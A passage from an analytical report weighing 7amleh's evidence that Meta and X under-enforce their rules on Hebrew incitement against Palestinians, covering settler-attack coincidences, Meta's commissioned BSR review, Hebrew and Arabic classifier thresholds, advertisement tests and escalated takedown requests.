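| Chance that such a village has an attack or disruption anyway | Chance that at least four of five do |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 0.7% |
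| 40% | 9% |
| 60% | 34% |
| 80% | 74% |

The West Bank has several hundred Palestinian towns and villages, so for an average one the top rows of the table probably apply, and four out of five would be a remarkable coincidence. But these villages may not be average. In an earlier season, masked settlers on their way to the groves of Burin and Beita attacked harvesters with clubs and stones, according to Mistaclim's *Settler Terror Runs Rampant, The Anti-Coup Camp Keeps Its Eyes Shut*. Burin and Asira al-Qibliya are also close together, near the same settlement, so attacks on them are hardly independent. The lower rows may be more realistic for villages like these, and in those rows four out of five means little. A fair comparison would use unnamed villages that are as close to settlements and had been attacked as often before.

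The order of events is also uncertain. In Duma, the reported attack came three days after an incident described in one of the posts, but the post could have appeared at any point after that incident, including after the attack. Trouble in a village may also prompt people to post about it, in which case named villages would have more attacks even if nobody acted on what they read.

A comparison could deal with much of this by counting only the attacks that followed the first post about each village. It still might not show whether the posts caused the attacks, because settlers who have already decided to attack Duma may post about it first. Their posts would help the farmers and the army prepare, but deleting them might not prevent the attack.

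## Do the findings show that platforms under-enforce their rules in Hebrew?

Meta has left up Hebrew posts that broke its rules, and there is good evidence that in 2021 and 2023 it policed Arabic more strictly than Hebrew. Most of this evidence comes from a review that Meta commissioned, leaked documents, test advertisements and posts that 7amleh reported, and very little comes from the Violence Indicator's totals. Much less is known about X, or about how well either company moderates Hebrew in 2026.

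### Nashif's argument

In a 2026 interview for Middle East Eye's *Meta 'financially enabling' Israeli settler violence against Palestinians, report says*, Nashif accused Meta of discriminating against Palestinian users, journalists and media for a decade. He said it had removed their posts, suspended their accounts and made their pages harder to find, while "allowing, freely, genocidal and violent rhetoric in Hebrew". He added that Meta had done little in response to "many alerts and warnings" from 7amleh and other groups.

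His newest complaint is that settler-linked pages and far-right media earn money through Meta's programmes for creators. The interview accompanied 7amleh's study of these earnings, *Monetizing Occupation*. One of the paid pages belongs to the Israeli rapper Yoav Eliasi, whose posts celebrated destruction in Gaza. Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza can't join Meta's programmes, whatever they post. Nashif said the payments create a "vicious cycle" by encouraging people to produce more violent material. Meta did not respond to Middle East Eye's request for comment.

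7amleh makes the argument most fully in *Meta's Role in Amplifying Harmful Content During Genocide in Gaza*, by its policy manager, Abukhater (2025). Abukhater says Meta could afford to moderate Hebrew properly but hasn't made it a priority. He also concedes some progress, since the worst Hebrew terms had become harder to find by searching.

### What the totals leave out

7amleh's yearly totals do not show that the posts broke a platform's rules, that they stayed up, or that the platform treats comparable Arabic posts more strictly. 7amleh needs evidence of the first two to show under-enforcement, and of all three to show a double standard.

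7amleh's definition of hateful content is broader than most platforms' rules, and Abukhater's partial breakdown for Facebook suggests that the difference matters a great deal. Of more than 2.5 million Facebook posts flagged in 2024, the system classed about 208,000 as hate speech, 17,403 as incitement and 410,000 as smears against individuals. These three categories make up about a quarter of the total, and incitement alone makes up less than 1%. Abukhater doesn't say what the rest contained.

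The posts he reproduces also vary in how clearly they break the rules. In May 2025 Bezalel Smotrich, the finance minister, wrote on Facebook that two West Bank towns "should look like" Shejaiya and Tel Sultan, areas of Gaza that Israel had devastated. The post was still up when 7amleh published it, and it is hard to see how it complied with a ban on advocating violence. But Abukhater's examples of dehumanising language include a post by Danny Danon, Israel's ambassador to the United Nations, about a video of Hamas kidnapping soldiers. Danon called the kidnappers "vile human animals", and a moderator could reasonably decide that this was abuse of Hamas rather than of Palestinians.

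Sometimes 7amleh and Meta disagree about what the rules cover. In April 2025 a religious group associated with the Israeli army posted "Nakba 1948 - 2025, If you want, it's not a fairytale". The Nakba is the Palestinian name for the mass displacement of 1948, so the post reads as a call to repeat it. 7amleh escalated the post to Meta, which found no violation. If Meta's rules don't cover coded calls for expulsion, stricter enforcement wouldn't remove this post.

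Nashif has also criticised the rules themselves. According to The Guardian's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* (2024), Meta told moderators to remove "boycott Jewish shops" and "boycott Muslim shops" but to allow "boycott Arab stores". Meta's spokesperson said that boycotts based on nationality are usually political protest. Nashif replied that Arabs come from many countries, while Israelis belong to one state, so the comparison favours Israel. He may be right, but a moderator who leaves up "boycott Arab stores" is following Meta's rules.

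In January 2025 Meta changed those rules to allow more derogatory speech about ethnic and national groups, and said its automated filters would concentrate on severe violations. It said the aim was to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. Qadi cites leaked guidance that let users post "Mexican immigrants are trash!" If Meta applies the same standard to Arabs, leaving up a Hebrew post that calls Arabs trash would have been under-enforcement in 2024 but within the rules in 2025. The number of hateful posts could therefore rise while under-enforcement fell.

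The totals also don't show how long the posts stayed up. Each was online when 7amleh collected it, so it had got past any filter that ran before then, but Meta or X could have deleted it an hour later. 7amleh's index doesn't report how many posts were still up after a day or a week.

### The comparison of X with Facebook

7amleh infers a difference in moderation between X and Facebook from how much of the flagged content it found on each. In 2024, 79% of that content came from X and 21% from Facebook, although 37% of Israeli users are on X and 87% are on Facebook. 7amleh concluded that this "proves" X doesn't moderate violent Hebrew content at all, though elsewhere in the same index it says X "almost doesn't". The Facebook data also covered twice as many users as the X data, so 7amleh flagged about 7.5 times as much content per user on X.

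However, 7amleh used a keyword search on X but not on Facebook, which could produce a large gap even if both platforms moderated identically. Suppose that each site has a million Hebrew posts, of which 50,000 are hateful, and that neither site deletes anything. A keyword search on X might find 30,000 of the hateful posts, while a sample of 100,000 typical Facebook comments would contain about 5,000 hateful ones, so X would appear to have six times as much hate speech.

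Adjusting for the number of users doesn't solve this, because people may use the platforms differently. Many Israelis may use Facebook mainly to share family photographs or buy second-hand furniture, while a few people on X argue about politics all day. 7amleh says that relatively few users wrote the violent tweets. The old index found most of its posts on Facebook in 2017, so the same reasoning would have suggested then that Twitter was the better-moderated site. These figures can't show that X moderates Hebrew less than Facebook does, although it may well do so.

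### What Meta's reviewers and documents show

The best evidence of a difference between languages comes from a review that Meta paid for. After the fighting of May 2021, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputed moderation decisions, recommended an independent examination of how the company treated Arabic and Hebrew content. Meta hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which examined internal data and interviewed staff. BSR published its findings in September 2022 as *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine*.

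BSR found that Meta had a classifier to detect hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the fighting. It detected potentially violating posts before anyone reported them at a much higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew. BSR concluded that, after allowing for the number of users, Meta under-enforced its rules more in Hebrew and over-enforced them more in Arabic.

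These findings support both parts of Nashif's argument, and Meta had no reason to commission evidence in his favor. But BSR had no data on how often posts in each language actually broke the rules, so differences in what people wrote could explain some of the difference in detection. For example, Hamas governed Gaza and Meta banned praise of Hamas, so Palestinians were more likely to break that rule when discussing their own politics. Meta also had no measure of under-enforcement, so BSR based its conclusion about it largely on documents and interviews. BSR found no intentional bias. It also found that Meta had missed incitement against Israelis and praise of Hamas, and had wrongly removed some Israeli posts.

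Meta launched a Hebrew classifier in 2022, and in September 2023 it marked the recommendation to build a working one as complete (Meta, 2023). 7amleh welcomed the classifier in its *22-28 September Digital Rights Weekly Update* and asked Meta to publish data on the classifier's accuracy. The war began about a week later. According to the Middle East Institute, Meta then admitted internally that it had not been using the classifier on Instagram comments, because it had too little data.

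Meanwhile, Meta had made its Arabic filter stricter. A classifier scores each post by how likely it is to break the rules, and Meta sets the threshold at which it acts. The Intercept's *Facebook Approved an Israeli Ad Calling for Assassination of Pro-Palestine Activist* (2023) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Meta had cut this threshold for Arabic from 80% to 25%. The system would now act on a post that scored 40%, which it would previously have left alone. If the scores are accurate, six in ten such posts break no rule.

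In the autumn of 2023, Meta was suppressing Arabic posts that its system rated as probably harmless, while its Hebrew classifier did not cover Instagram comments. This is the clearest evidence of a double standard, although it doesn't show how many posts were affected in either language.

Meta told UN experts, in reply to them, that it had classifiers for both Arabic and Hebrew. This is compatible with the leak, because a company can have a classifier without using it everywhere. Meta (2024) also said it had increased its moderation resources for Hebrew after 7 October, but did not say by how much.

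The documents that The Guardian obtained, from the spring of 2024, describe a system in which human experts check decisions by moderators and automated systems against Meta's policies and score languages for "policy precision". Arabic, English, Spanish and Thai had scores, but Hebrew did not. For some Hebrew decisions, the documents called scoring "unfeasible" because of an "absence of translation", which a former employee attributed to a lack of reviewers who knew Hebrew. Meta replied that it had several ways to measure accuracy in Hebrew, including checks by Hebrew-speaking reviewers and auditors.

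The lack of a score would have made bad decisions by Meta on Hebrew content harder to notice, though it doesn't show that the decisions were bad. Even a score wouldn't have settled whether Meta under-enforced its rules, because it grades only decisions that have been made and could miss a hateful post that no moderator or filter had flagged.

In its final update, in December 2025, Meta (2025) reported that it had fully implemented 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations. Since November 2024 it has sent Arabic posts to moderators likely to understand the dialect, which addresses one of BSR's explanations for wrongful removals. The update describes no new work on Hebrew. Meta also decided not to track how much hate speech targets particular groups, citing limited resources, so it won't have its own figure for hatred of Palestinians to compare with 7amleh's.

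### The advertisement tests

7amleh has tested Meta's filters by submitting advertisements that obviously broke the rules. The idea came in October 2023, when Nashif saw a Facebook advertisement calling for the assassination of Paul Larudee, an American pro-Palestinian activist. Ad Kan, a right-wing Israeli group, had paid for it. Nashif reported it and Facebook took it down, but the company's review should have stopped it from running.

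The following month 7amleh submitted 19 Hebrew advertisements, including calls to burn Gaza and to "wipe out" its women, children and elderly. Facebook approved all of them within an hour, according to 7amleh's *Meta Should Stop Profiting from Hate* (2023). 7amleh cancelled them before publication, as planned. Meta's spokesperson told The Intercept that the company had approved them by mistake, and that it can review advertisements again once they are live.

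7amleh repeated the test on 26 May 2025 with 40 Hebrew advertisements, half aimed at users in Israel and half at users in the West Bank. One read, "Not to erase Gaza... but to burn it with all its inhabitants." Facebook approved all 40. If its review caught one in ten such advertisements, each independently of the others, the chance that all 40 would pass is about 1.5%. The advertisements were probably too similar for the results to be independent, but the review clearly wasn't working on this kind of text.

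The tests avoid most of the problems with the yearly totals, because 7amleh wrote the texts and their meaning is clear. The tests are less informative about ordinary posts. The Intercept could not establish whether Meta used its Hebrew hostile speech classifier on advertisements, and Meta's spokesperson didn't answer when asked whether the approvals reflected a problem with the classifier.

The tests also don't show a double standard. In 2023, 7amleh submitted the same texts in Arabic, and Facebook approved those too. It rejected the Hebrew versions after The Intercept asked about them, while the Arabic ones remained approved. Another group had earlier submitted advertisements inciting violence against the Rohingya, a persecuted minority in Myanmar, and these passed the same review. Meta therefore seems to screen advertisements poorly in several languages. To test for bias against Palestinians,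 7amleh would also have to submit Arabic advertisements calling for violence against Israelis.

### What platforms did with reported posts

When Meta removes a post after 7amleh escalates it, both sides presumably agree that the post broke the rules and that Meta had missed it. Between October 2023 and May 2025, 7amleh escalated 2,265 cases on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and Abukhater says that Meta removed most of them. That means Meta should have caught more than 1,100 posts itself. These removals are good evidence that under-enforcement happens, but they can't show how common it is, because 7amleh chose which posts to escalate.

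For 2025, Qadi divides the 1,271 escalated cases of harmful content across all platforms into removals, negative replies, cases in process and others. The largest group contains 797 cases, so platforms removed at most 63% of the posts. A negative reply might mean that a company ignored its own rules or that the post didn't break them. Qadi gives no reasons for the replies and doesn't separate Hebrew posts from those in other languages.

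The Israeli government seems to have had more success with its own takedown requests. Qadi cites leaked data published by Drop Site News showing that Meta complied with 94% of Israel's requests after 7 October 2023. Meta removed more than 90,000 posts, often within 30 seconds, and the requests mainly concerned users in Arab and Muslim-majority countries. Israel may have picked clearer violations than 7amleh did, but a decision made in 30 seconds can't have involved much human review. BSR had recommended that Meta publish the number of these government requests, and in December 2025 Meta said it was still working on this.

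But some Arabic incitement also stays up. CyberWell is an Israeli non-profit that monitors antisemitism and, like 7amleh, is a trusted partner of Meta. It studied Arabic posts that used "son of a Jew" as an insult (CyberWell, 2026). TikTok removed 80% of them, Meta 59% and X none. Meta removed every post with explicitly violent rhetoric. CyberWell's announcement doesn't give the number of posts. Some of them may have been within the rules, since people often use the phrase against political rivals who aren't Jewish.

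The results complicate the claim that Meta is strict with Arabic and lenient with Hebrew. Meta may be strict about Arabic posts that mention banned organisations, as BSR's findings suggest, while missing much of the hatred expressed in everyday language. X removed none of the posts, which fits 7amleh's view that it moderates very little. Because these posts were in Arabic, this suggests that X neglects moderation generally rather than being especially tolerant of Hebrew.

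7amleh's main evidence that platforms over-enforce their rules against Palestinian speech is *The Platformicide of Palestine*, a study written with Fabio Cristiano of Utrecht University. It covers 3,520 cases that users reported between 2021 and 2025. In almost 70% of them, according to Mondoweiss' *New report details Meta's crackdown on Palestinian digital content* (2026), Meta did not clearly tell users which policy they had broken. The study acknowledges that the cases are not a random sample, so they can't show how often Meta wrongly removes Palestinian posts.

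### More automation in Hebrew, less in Arabic

7amleh objects to automated moderation of Arabic but asks for more of it in Hebrew. It takes both positions in *Digital Rights Advocates Share Concern Over Meta's Updated Hate Speech Policy*, where it warns that stricter rules on attacks against "Zionists" would lead to wider censorship of Palestinians and their allies, and blames the lack of effective Hebrew classifiers for millions of inciting conversations that stayed online.

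An aggressive Hebrew filter would make the same kinds of mistakes as the Arabic one. It might delete a post by an Israeli who quotes "Erase Gaza" to condemn it, or by a Palestinian citizen of Israel who writes angrily in Hebrew about the war. 7amleh's classifier may also flag many harmless posts. That is tolerable in a research tool, but if Meta's filter made the same errors, it would delete those posts.

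The best reply is that 7amleh is asking for equal standards, so it can consistently want fewer wrongful removals in Arabic and fewer missed threats in Hebrew. Meta could use classifiers in both languages to find suspicious posts, then have people who know the language and the politics decide the doubtful cases. It could choose thresholds that produce similar rates of wrongful removal in both languages, and let users appeal. These measures would be expensive, especially if Meta still has too few Hebrew reviewers.

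7amleh's recommendations mostly follow this approach. Abukhater asks Meta to develop classifiers equitably, include Hebrew in its precision scores and employ trained Hebrew moderation teams, so that it no longer relies on civil society groups to find incitement. Qadi asks platforms to explain removals, allow appeals and keep deleted content for a reasonable period. He also asks them to publish the keyword lists they use in moderation, though 7amleh has not published the keywords for its own index.

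BSR recommended that Meta tell users how a post broke the rules, as well as which rule it broke. In December 2025 Meta said that it already did so in the vast majority of cases and would not prioritise the rest, so some users will have to appeal without knowing how their post is supposed to have broken the rules.
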